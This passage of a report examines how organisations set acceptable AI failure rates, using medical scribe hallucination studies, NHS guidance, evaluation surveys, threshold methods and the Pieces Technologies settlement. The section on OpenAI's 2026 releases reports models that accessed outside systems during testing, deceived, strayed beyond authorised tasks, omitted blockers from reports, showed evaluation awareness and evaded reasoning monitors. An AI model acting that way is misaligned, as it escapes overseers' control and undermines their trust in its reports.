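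| Share judged major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The headline rate of 1.47% sounds low because it is per sentence, and a note has about 29 sentences. There were 0.19 major hallucinations per note, so up to one note in five contained one. A single hallucination is more likely to cause harm than a single omission, as the researchers conclude, because a larger share of hallucinations were major. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a trust needs the counts per note to decide which hazard deserves more attention.

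Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted what someone had said, as with the penicillin allergy. The researchers were most worried by negations, which appeared mostly in the note's treatment plan.

The totals combine good and bad configurations, so they do not describe any one product. Rewriting the instructions cut major hallucinations across the 25 notes from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten, although minor hallucinations rose from five to seven. Making the model extract the clinical facts before writing the note raised major hallucinations from four to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Tortus dropped that idea without a full safety assessment because the error counts were already too high. Because a plausible change can make a tool much worse, a vendor has good reason to repeat the whole test after any change.

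The researchers rated the risk of each kind of major error by estimating its likelihood from how often it appeared in an experiment's notes, judging its potential harm and reading the score off the matrix. But each experiment had only 25 notes, so a single occurrence is a rate of 4%, and an error that never appeared could still affect as many as 11% of notes. The sample is therefore too small to support the "very low" rating that reduced the invented allergy's score to 2. By the rule of three, showing that an error's rate is below 1% requires about 300 notes without that error.

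Asgari and colleagues report that their best configurations made fewer errors than human note-takers. With the rewritten instructions, the tool averaged 0.32 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, including minor ones. The researchers cite an estimate that a note written by a person contains at least one error and four omissions. The tool's lead on hallucinations is substantial, but the difference in omissions could easily come from different counting rules. Tortus developed and tested its configurations on the same 25 consultations, so the best one would probably do somewhat worse on new consultations.

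### Later error rates

Studies since then have not settled on a typical rate. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), the researcher Topaz estimated hallucination rates at around 1–3% and said physical examinations were especially prone to them. In the Tortus result, by contrast, most hallucinations were in the assessment and plan. Doctors often examine a patient without describing each finding aloud, so the model may fill in findings it did not hear. An invented normal examination could conceal a serious condition.

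A 2025 study in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health* reported much worse results. In tests of five commercial scribes on 14 simulated consultations, the mean error rate was 26.3%, according to Praxis EMR's *Ambient AI in Medicine*. Praxis, which sells medical-records software, uses the result to argue against ambient scribes. Cases contained an average of 3.0 errors that could cause moderate to severe harm, with a range of 0 to 21.

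The 26.3% is 18 times the 1.47% rate in the Tortus study, but much of that gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. Including omissions, the Tortus notes had about 0.8 major errors each. If a "case" in the Mayo study means one note, its rate of potentially harmful errors was less than four times that. Differences in the products, harder consultations or a looser definition of harm could explain the rest.

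*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 proposal for a reporting checklist, reports that published hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies by Bednarczyk and colleagues. Only two of those studies tested their systems on data from other institutions, and only one analysed the risk to patients. Most published rates therefore lack the severity information that a trust needs for the matrix. The rate that Pieces Technologies advertised is an exception, because it included only severe errors.

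### How much depends on the clinician

NHS England requires users to review and approve a scribe's output before doing anything further with it, and lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks. *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025), from the Australian health-safety commission (ACSQHC), also warns that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias and asks them to review every output for accuracy. Review is still worthwhile, but a safety case can't assume that it catches every error, and the allergy example shows that the exact share it catches can decide whether a risk is acceptable.

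In 2026, staff at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, reported that software made by Abridge often produced inaccurate notes that they had to correct, according to the OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026). Such reports show that clinicians find errors, but not how many they miss. A trust could measure this by planting known errors in draft notes from simulated consultations and counting how many its clinicians catch.

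Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. If a draft wrongly says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the doctor may remember the patient saying the opposite, but if it leaves out a real allergy, nothing on the page reminds the doctor of it. As the tool improves, doctors will find fewer errors and may read less carefully, so a trust that measured the catch rate in the first month should measure it again later.

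NHS England asks deployers to report any concern about a medical device to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. A scribe that summarises consultations is likely to count as a medical device. Trusts should also report safety concerns through their local incident systems, which feed a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events. NHS England does not limit these reports to cases of actual harm, so they could include an invented allergy that a doctor spots in the draft.

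At the Tortus study's average rate, 200,000 notes a year would contain about 37,000 major hallucinations, but few doctors would file a report for a line they had deleted in two seconds. Incident reports will mostly cover errors that someone noticed after they entered a record, so a low count may mean that the tool is safe or that nobody is checking the notes. NHS England therefore also asks trusts to audit notes and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

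The duty to review also affects who may be held responsible for a mistake. SSLMCs reports NHS England's position that the deploying organisation or the individual clinician is liable for a scribe that does not meet NHS England's standards. Even if the product is compliant, the NHS organisation may be liable for harm to a patient. The doctor who approves a draft makes the last check and may be blamed for missing an error.

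### OpenAI's release decisions in 2026

Much of OpenAI's public policy depends on what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework does not define "sufficiently" with a number, and OpenAI has no national matrix to apply to its models.

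OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, addresses catastrophic risks under an American law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. It mostly does not cover ordinary errors, such as a business's assistant misquoting a price.

In August 2026, an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safety rules were outdated and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger safeguards,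 so the highest rating does not by itself rule out release.

On 28 September, however, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

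OpenAI did not publish the standard the model had missed. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from researchers, several of whom welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford said OpenAI had not explained publicly what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the case to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. All brakes have some failure rate, so the useful question is what rate the maker must meet. Baronchelli also said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

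On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published guidelines for the documents it wanted to require before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models gain unexpected complexity as they become more capable. Developers have to argue about a model that did not exist a few months earlier, without the decades of failure data that nuclear engineers have for parts such as valves.

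By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a progression from research to staff use to public release, with a review before each move. OpenAI said the stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month with weaknesses it had already measured. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. A company that builds its own product on the model would presumably have to write and test similar instructions itself.

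The model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Evaluation awareness makes good test results weaker evidence about real use, and a monitor that the model can evade may catch less than the safety case assumes.

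Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's review and GPT-6.2 Astra passed, but not how far apart the two models were or whether OpenAI would have released GPT-6.2 Astra without the Codex remedy. A deployer can use the published test results when choosing a model, but OpenAI's approval can't replace the deployer's own threshold.

### The risk of arguing only one side

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, criticised the whole method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

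A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers because they widely assumed it was safe after decades of successful flights. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to use.

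*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, addresses the problem of bias. It keeps the structure of claims and evidence but requires the writers to search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. For the note-taking tool, one defeater is that doctors at the end of a long clinic approve drafts without reading them. The trust would have to answer this with evidence, such as how many planted errors doctors catch, or lower its estimate of how many mistakes review catches.

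This helps only if the people looking for defeaters are willing to find them. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys protects its safety officer from conflicting delivery targets, but the officer is still part of the trust and oversees the assessment they later approve. OpenAI's advisory group consists of its own leaders, and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. An outside reviewer is more independent, but still needs access to failed tests as well as successful ones. The reviewer could be a regulator or a certifier whose tests an insurer relies on, as with the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents.

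OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite having a commercial reason to release it, which is evidence against the strongest version of Leveson's criticism. But OpenAI did so before it added safety cases to its procedures, so the decision is stronger evidence about the company's tests and its willingness to act on them than about safety cases.

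## What surveys and interviews show about how deployers set thresholds

The Government Digital Service, the NHS and OpenAI publish more about their release decisions than most organisations. For other deployers, the main evidence comes from surveys and interviews. None of the main studies reports what share of deployers set a numerical threshold. Their findings about testing suggest that a minority do, and that most teams release a product once people who know the subject have looked at its outputs and found them good enough.

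### Release by inspection

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies AI agents, products in which a model carries out a task over several steps and can use other software. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

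Every survey question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods, which let them choose several. Of these, 74% relied on people (experts, operators or end users) to check outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Among the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product.

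The study's 13 headline findings do not cover acceptance thresholds, but 15 of the 20 teams could not have applied the simplest kind, a minimum score on a fixed set of questions. A team without such a benchmark can still have a numerical threshold, such as a maximum number of complaints per thousand conversations. The teams that do have a benchmark may not have chosen a pass mark.

Some teams had good reasons. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, and the team learns of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. Another team customises its product so heavily for each client that a common test would not work. In the survey, 26% of respondents said they had no meaningful baseline for their agent. Without one, a deployer can hardly estimate the savings and costs used in the break-even formula.

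The percentages are rough. Even if the 31 respondents had been a random sample, the true share relying on human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through Berkeley events, an online course and their own professional networks. The study also left out products that never reached a pilot, so it may undercount teams that had a threshold, such as those that tested a product and dropped it because it failed too often. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

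Smaller studies have found similar results. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing models, in fields including healthcare, law and education. The practices they found started with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression of its answers. The researchers defend these checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable outputs, but also want to help teams become more systematic.

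Some of the 19 had plenty of evaluation data but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model, so they did not know what to fix. If such a team finds that its product's failure rate is over the threshold, it has to restrict the product, withdraw it or decide that the threshold was too strict.

van der Maden and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc. Microsoft has more money and expertise than almost any other deployer, so it would be surprising if the average company did much better at the time. Most of this evidence dates from 2025 or before, however, and practice may have changed along with the models.

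### Limits on autonomy

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% of practitioners named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. The researchers found that teams get unreliable agents into production by restricting what the agents can do before a person intervenes. Of 60 respondents, 68% had agents that take at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% had agents that take fewer than five.

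Short runs are more likely to succeed than long ones. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a fifty-step task only 61%. A person who checks the work every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

Other limits reduce the harm a failure can do. One team's agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system. Agents that can make changes sometimes work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where automated checks run before any change goes live. Teams also release to their own employees first, because an error does less harm when an employee finds and reports it than when a customer does. Internal staff were the main users of 52% of the deployed agents. In the break-even formula, these measures lower the cost of a wrong output, so the deployer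 can accept more wrong outputs.

Having a person check the output is a sensible way to manage a product whose failure rate nobody knows, but it depends on how many errors that person catches. A deployer that has never measured how many errors its reviewers miss does not know its residual failure rate. The same problem applies to note-taking tools in the NHS.

Teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. In some of these products, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, experts reviewed the answers that scored below a cut-off, and the team checked a random sample of the rest. The cut-off is a numerical threshold, but it applies to individual answers rather than to the product as a whole. Lowering it gives experts less to read but lets more errors reach users.

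### Two numerical gates

Some developers set pass marks for the whole product. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a marketing analytics application whose releases must meet five criteria. These include completing at least 80% of test tasks, keeping track of the context in at least 90% of long research conversations, citing authoritative sources in at least 80% of the cases that need them, and answering within 15 seconds 95% of the time.

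The developers chose these numbers from pilot runs to balance stability against the speed of releases. They set the figure for sources at 80% because they had seen that users expect citations for at least four out of five such claims. Numbers chosen this way are useful for detecting when a new version is worse than the last one. Meeting them is weaker evidence that the first version was good enough, because the pilot shows what the application can do, not how much harm its mistakes cause. The Government Digital Service held back a GOV.UK prototype with 80% accuracy, but a marketing analyst can presumably recognize a useless answer and ask again, which is harder for someone who gets a wrong answer about a benefit.

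The pilot also showed that one criterion was redundant. The developers had planned to score success and helpfulness separately, but the two scores ranked all 38 runs identically because they used the same logic to detect problems. A release that met both criteria would have passed only one independent test.

*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for high-stakes uses, requires a product to reach a minimum score on every dimension of quality. For example, a medical assistant that scores 98% on tone, 97% on relevance and 75% on drug doses averages 90%. A deployer that looked only at the average could release it, but a separate 95% minimum for doses would prevent that. A team that abandons a product before release records which dimensions failed and why. The framework does not supply the minimums, and describes each as "a number somebody has to defend". GOV.UK Chat's published criteria also lack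 minimums.

### How the list of failures gets chosen

Pan and colleagues found that teams commonly decide what to test for by writing a first set of questions with agreed answers, collecting what users actually ask, and adding to the set as experts review it. The set therefore grows out of failures that someone has already seen, and it may not include a rare but severe failure until that failure happens.

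People also change their list of criteria as they work through it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model reads a product's prompt and proposes criteria such as length or tone. The user edits the criteria, and a model writes several automated checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that agree best with those marks, based on how many bad outputs each check catches and how many good ones it wrongly rejects.

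Nine practitioners who use language models at work tried EvalGen. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out what those criteria were partly by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards, and some went back to change earlier grades. The study cannot establish how common this is, because it had only nine participants and the researchers supplied the task. Shankar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before people have judged some outputs.

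The measured failure rate can therefore change while the product stays the same. Suppose the online furniture shop will release its assistant if no more than 6% of answers are wrong. A reviewer grades 200 answers and marks 10 (5%) as wrong. Near the end, she reads an answer that explains the refund rules correctly but leaves out the deadline, and decides that this should count as a failure. She regrades the whole batch by the new rule and finds 18 failures (9%), so the assistant no longer passes.

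The second figure is probably better, because the reviewer now understands what customers need. But criteria can also become more lenient, especially if the launch date is close. Reviewers can guard against this by arguing about the rule on one batch, settling it, and then measuring the rate on a fresh batch.

Later work suggests caution about handing either job to a model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews research on rubrics, the written lists of criteria that judges apply. Model-written rubrics tended to favour surface features such as format and length, and to neglect safety limits and whether a task was feasible. Giving the model more computing time did not close the gap. A deployer that lets a model draft its list of failures should therefore expect to add the most serious ones by hand.

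*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether an automated judge changes its verdict when the criterion changes. The researchers took 1,000 medical conversations with answers from the models Gemma and LLaMA, and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so that an answer that had passed should now fail. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of the Gemma cases and 32.2% of the LLaMA cases. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, but some may still not have been true opposites. If the furniture shop's judge behaved the same way, the shop could add missing deadlines to its list of failures and see little change in the score.

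### A procedure adapted from bank rules

Banks have long had to decide when a statistical model, for instance one that predicts loan defaults, is reliable enough to use. Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, adapted this practice to language models. The researchers worked at the investment company BlackRock. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Identify the risks of the particular use and how much risk the stakeholders will tolerate, then express the tolerance as a percentage. If they accept 5% hallucinated answers, the required confidence level is 95%.
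2. Collect questions, source documents and answers, and have people label each answer as hallucinated or not.
3. Score the answers with an automated metric, use part of the data to find the score that matches the confidence level, and check on the rest that it works.

For the first step, the paper suggests asking stakeholders to choose between hypothetical combinations of accuracy and error, then fitting a curve to their choices. The idea comes from prospect theory, which describes how people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A questionnaire would be simpler, but the paper cites studies that found problems with questionnaires, and it leaves the choice of method to future work. The procedure therefore doesn't produce the 5%, which is the part a deployer most needs help with.

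They tried out the third step on HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 labelled answers, of which 7,703 were usable. Three software tools, each running on the small model GPT-4o mini, scored the answers for faithfulness to the source document, from 0 to 1. An answer passes if its score reaches the threshold. One method looked for the threshold that would let a chosen share of the faithful answers through:

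| Share of faithful answers to let through | UpTrain | DeepEval | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A more cautious stakeholder, who asks for 97.5% instead of 95%, gets a threshold of 0, which lets every answer through, including all the hallucinated ones. Sarmah and colleagues attribute this to the method's limited ability to tell good answers from bad. The percentage also seems to change meaning. In the first step, 95% meant that at most 5% of answers would be hallucinated, but in the table it means that 95% of the faithful answers pass, regardless of how many hallucinated ones also pass.

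Another of their methods comes closer to the original meaning by limiting the share of hallucinated answers that pass, but the deployer still has to know how often the product hallucinates. Suppose a filter passes 5% of hallucinated answers and 60% of faithful ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, users see 545 answers, 5 of them hallucinated (0.9%). If 400 are hallucinated, users see 380 answers, 20 of them hallucinated (5.3%).

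The researchers got their best results from conformal prediction, a technique that may label an answer "faithful", "hallucinated" or both. Its labels include the right one at least as often as the user requires, but it can meet a high requirement by giving both, which leaves the answer undecided. At 95% confidence, even with the best of their statistical models, it gave both labels to between 62% and 65% of answers, depending on the tool. A deployer could send those answers to human reviewers, but would then pay people to read most of the output. A stronger model than GPT-4o mini would probably leave fewer answers undecided.

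The paper does not name any company that uses the procedure, and it tests the procedure only on public data. The researchers state that the views are their own and not BlackRock's, so their jobs there are not evidence that the company sets thresholds this way.

### What US banking guidance and NIST ask for

The bank rules that Sarmah and colleagues adapted date from 2011 and are no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced them with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving" (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance covers a bank's loan-default model but not its language model assistant.

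The guidance would not set a numerical threshold even if it did apply. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which should compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes and act when errors exceed the bank's own performance thresholds. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have the standing to get changes made. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

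The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI remains subject to the general risk-management expectations for banks. The regulators said they would ask for information on banks' use of AI. In July 2026, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. A US bank therefore has to manage the risk of its assistant, but this guidance does not require it to set a numerical threshold.

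The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, also lets deployers decide what failure rate to accept. Its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which Sarmah and colleagues also drew on, helps organisations rank their risks but does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the organisation and the use. If a risk is unacceptable, NIST advises stopping development or deployment until the risk can be managed.

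### What executives and underwriters report

Surveys of executives cover losses more than methods for setting thresholds. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries. It reported that 99% of their organisations had lost money through AI-related risks and that 64% had lost more than $1 million. The average loss was $4.4 million.

All the respondents to EY's survey had some responsibility for AI and worked at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to Insurance Journal (2025). For such a company, a $4.4 million loss is less than half a percent of a year's revenue. The executives reported the losses themselves, and "AI-related risks" can cover much more than wrong outputs. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the losses without knowing how many times each company used AI. EY sells advice on controlling AI risks, so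 it benefits from a finding that almost everyone needs better controls. The survey also found that companies with real-time monitoring were more likely to report revenue growth and cost savings, but better-run companies may be more likely both to monitor AI and to do well financially.

The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry body, surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at businesses that use generative AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey when it reports that over 90% of business leaders want insurance tailored to frontier AI, but "business leaders" is a broader group than the one surveyed. People whose job is buying insurance may be keener on it than other managers, and those who want a policy may not buy one. Interest was higher among companies that had already had serious AI incidents, which suggests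 that the first customers may be riskier than average.

Trout and colleagues also write that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, think their policyholders manage AI risk adequately. The Lloyd's Market Association ran the survey in 2025 and collected 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Of the respondents, 45% said policyholders managed the risk well enough to bring it to an acceptable level in most cases, 37% said well enough to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% said inadequately. The "nearly half" leaves out the 37%, so the underwriters were more confident than the quotation suggests.

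The respondents had little to base that confidence on. Many found the questions hard to answer because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI and have few claims to learn from. The association did not define "acceptable level" by a failure rate, so each respondent used their own threshold. Each scenario received only 6 to 19 responses. In the scenario closest to a language model product, in which AI gives a client wrong advice, 89% considered risk management adequate, although 33% did not know whether policyholders tested their systems properly. More than half thought such a loss could reach the full limit of the policy.

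Trout and colleagues contrast the underwriters' confidence with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. They conclude that underwriters probably underestimate the risk, and the full 82% would sharpen the contrast. But the Lloyd's survey covered all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, while Deloitte asked about autonomous agents. A company can lack mature rules for agents and still check its chatbot carefully. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and has a commercial interest in insurers taking it more seriously, though the underwriters themselves agree that data is lacking.

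## Pieces Technologies: advertising fewer than one severe error in 100,000

A deployer that has not measured a product's failure rate may rely on the vendor's figure. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement over the company's accuracy claims, which his office considered "likely inaccurate". Pieces maintained that its figures were right, and the settlement did not resolve the dispute.

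### The summaries and the advertised rates

Pieces' software reads a hospital patient's electronic record and drafts a "working summary" of the patient's condition and treatment. Doctors, nurses and case managers use the summaries to hand patients over to colleagues and plan discharges. In a case study, Pieces Technologies (2024) described a hospital that adopted the summaries to give its different professions a shared account of each patient. Errors may be harder to spot in these summaries than in a scribe's draft. The doctor who checks a scribe's note was at the consultation, but a nurse starting a shift may be reading the summary because she doesn't know the patient.

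In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had generated a million summaries for more than 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said the company was on track for less than one error in a million summaries. By the time of the settlement, the total had passed 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. By then the company was advertising a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, so a buyer could not tell from them which class was worse.

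The severe hallucination rate had apparently fallen by a factor of 100 in about a year. Out of 5.4 million summaries, up to 5,400 could contain a severe hallucination at the 2023 limit, and up to 54 at the later one. The software may have improved that much, but the difference could also be a notation error, since the 2023 headline gave the rate as "<.001" and the later advertising gave it as "<.001%". A careful buyer would have asked for the test results behind both figures.

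The 2023 announcement also compared the 0.1% rate with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. The first figure is a share of summaries, while the second is a share of patients. Pieces had written about 14 summaries per patient, so up to about 1.4% of patients could have had a severe hallucination in at least one summary. That would still be well below 10%, but a record covering years of care has more room for mistakes than a summary of one hospital stay.

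Pieces said it guaranteed its low rate by contract, through a programme called SafeRead. The announcement gave no details of what a hospital would receive if the software did worse. Such a guarantee would also depend on who decided whether an error was severe.

### How an error became "severe"

*Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives an example of why severity matters. If a consultation summary wrongly states that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment, whereas the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no effect. It was therefore reasonable for Pieces to report severe errors separately.

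Pieces said that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital care, and that it had spent several years building one. A spokesperson described the procedure to Healthcare Dive. The system picks summaries at random, and a second AI compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, corrects any severe hallucinations, and comments on the changes.

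This account covers who made the final judgement, but not what counted as a severe hallucination. A physician could reserve the word for errors likely to kill or permanently injure someone, or use it for any error that might change treatment. The second definition would include far more errors.

The physician also sees only what the second AI flags. If that AI misses half of the severe hallucinations, the measured rate will be half the true rate. Pieces could have estimated the share it misses by having physicians read some unflagged summaries too, or by planting known errors. Planting errors would take much less work when severe errors are this rare.

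It is also unclear whether Pieces counted severe hallucinations that the physician had corrected. Leaving out corrected errors is fair if the vendor checks every summary before anyone uses it. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes such a design, in which the vendor's system corrects drafts before clinicians see them. But if a vendor checks a random 5% of summaries and corrects the errors it finds, the other 95% reach the wards uncorrected, with the failure rate the sample had before correction.

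Some failures would not appear in a hallucination rate. A summary that leaves out a patient's blood thinner, for example, may contain no invented information. The software also predicts when patients will go home, and a wrong prediction would not normally count as a hallucination. In its case study, Pieces reported an "adjusted success rate" of 73.7% for predictions that a patient would leave that day or the next. A hospital that plans its beds around these predictions would need to know this figure as well as the hallucination rate.

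### From 4% to one in 100,000

Suppose another vendor's tool writes 100,000 summaries of 20 sentences each. Physicians check them all against the records and find that 4,000 contain a hallucination. In 400 of these, one hallucinated sentence could seriously harm the patient. An automated check with physician review, applied to every summary before release, would have corrected 380 of the 400.

| What the vendor counts | Failures | Denominator | Rate |
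|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any hallucination | 4,000 | 100,000 summaries | 4% |
| Summaries with a severe hallucination | 400 | 100,000 summaries | 0.4% |
| Summaries with a severe hallucination after correction | 20 | 100,000 summaries | 0.02% |
| Severe hallucinations after correction, per sentence | 20 | 2,000,000 sentences | 0.001% |

All four rates are true of the same tool, and the last is one in 100,000. The first is realistic for a product without such filters. For example, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* reports hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%), including both misread abbreviations and contradictions of the patient's notes.

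Pieces seems to have counted errors per summary, since Amarasingham's target was one error per million summaries. Even if the hypothetical vendor counted by summary instead of by sentence, it could still reach one in 100,000 by defining "severe" so narrowly that it covered only 100 of the 4,000 summaries, then correcting 99 of those. If a vendor advertises a rate without giving its definition or method, a hospital can't tell whether the product is very safe or "severe" is defined very narrowly.

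### How many summaries someone would have to check

By the rule of three, supporting the advertised rate would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors, or about 474,000 if one contained a severe error. Supporting the 2023 claim of less than 0.1% would have taken about 3,000 with none.

Such a test would need 300,000 summaries, less than 6% of the 5.4 million Pieces had produced. Checking them would be the greater obstacle. If a physician took three minutes to compare each summary with the record, the work would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years full-time. If a second AI flagged 2% of the summaries and the physician checked only those, it would take 300 hours. But if that AI caught only 80% of severe hallucinations, the vendor would have to screen 375,000 summaries without confirming a severe hallucination.

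Even an honest vendor with a good product could easily fail this test. If the true rate were one in 200,000, half the advertised maximum, a vendor checking 300,000 summaries would still have about a 78% chance of finding at least one severe error, and would then have to check more.

Tests in hospitals are usually much smaller. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study in which physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-drafted discharge summaries. They judged one likely to cause moderate harm and none likely to cause severe harm or death. This is encouraging, but with only 100 summaries, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

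### What Pieces agreed to

Paxton's office alleged that the advertised rates were false, misleading or deceptive under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a 1973 consumer-protection law. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces paid nothing. It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company makes promises to the state without admitting a violation. Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024) reports that the parties filed it for court approval in late August 2024.

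WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes the settlement's central promise. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark for its generative AI's output, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. If Pieces chooses the auditor, a hospital might learn that an outsider had confirmed the error rate but not how Pieces defined "severe".

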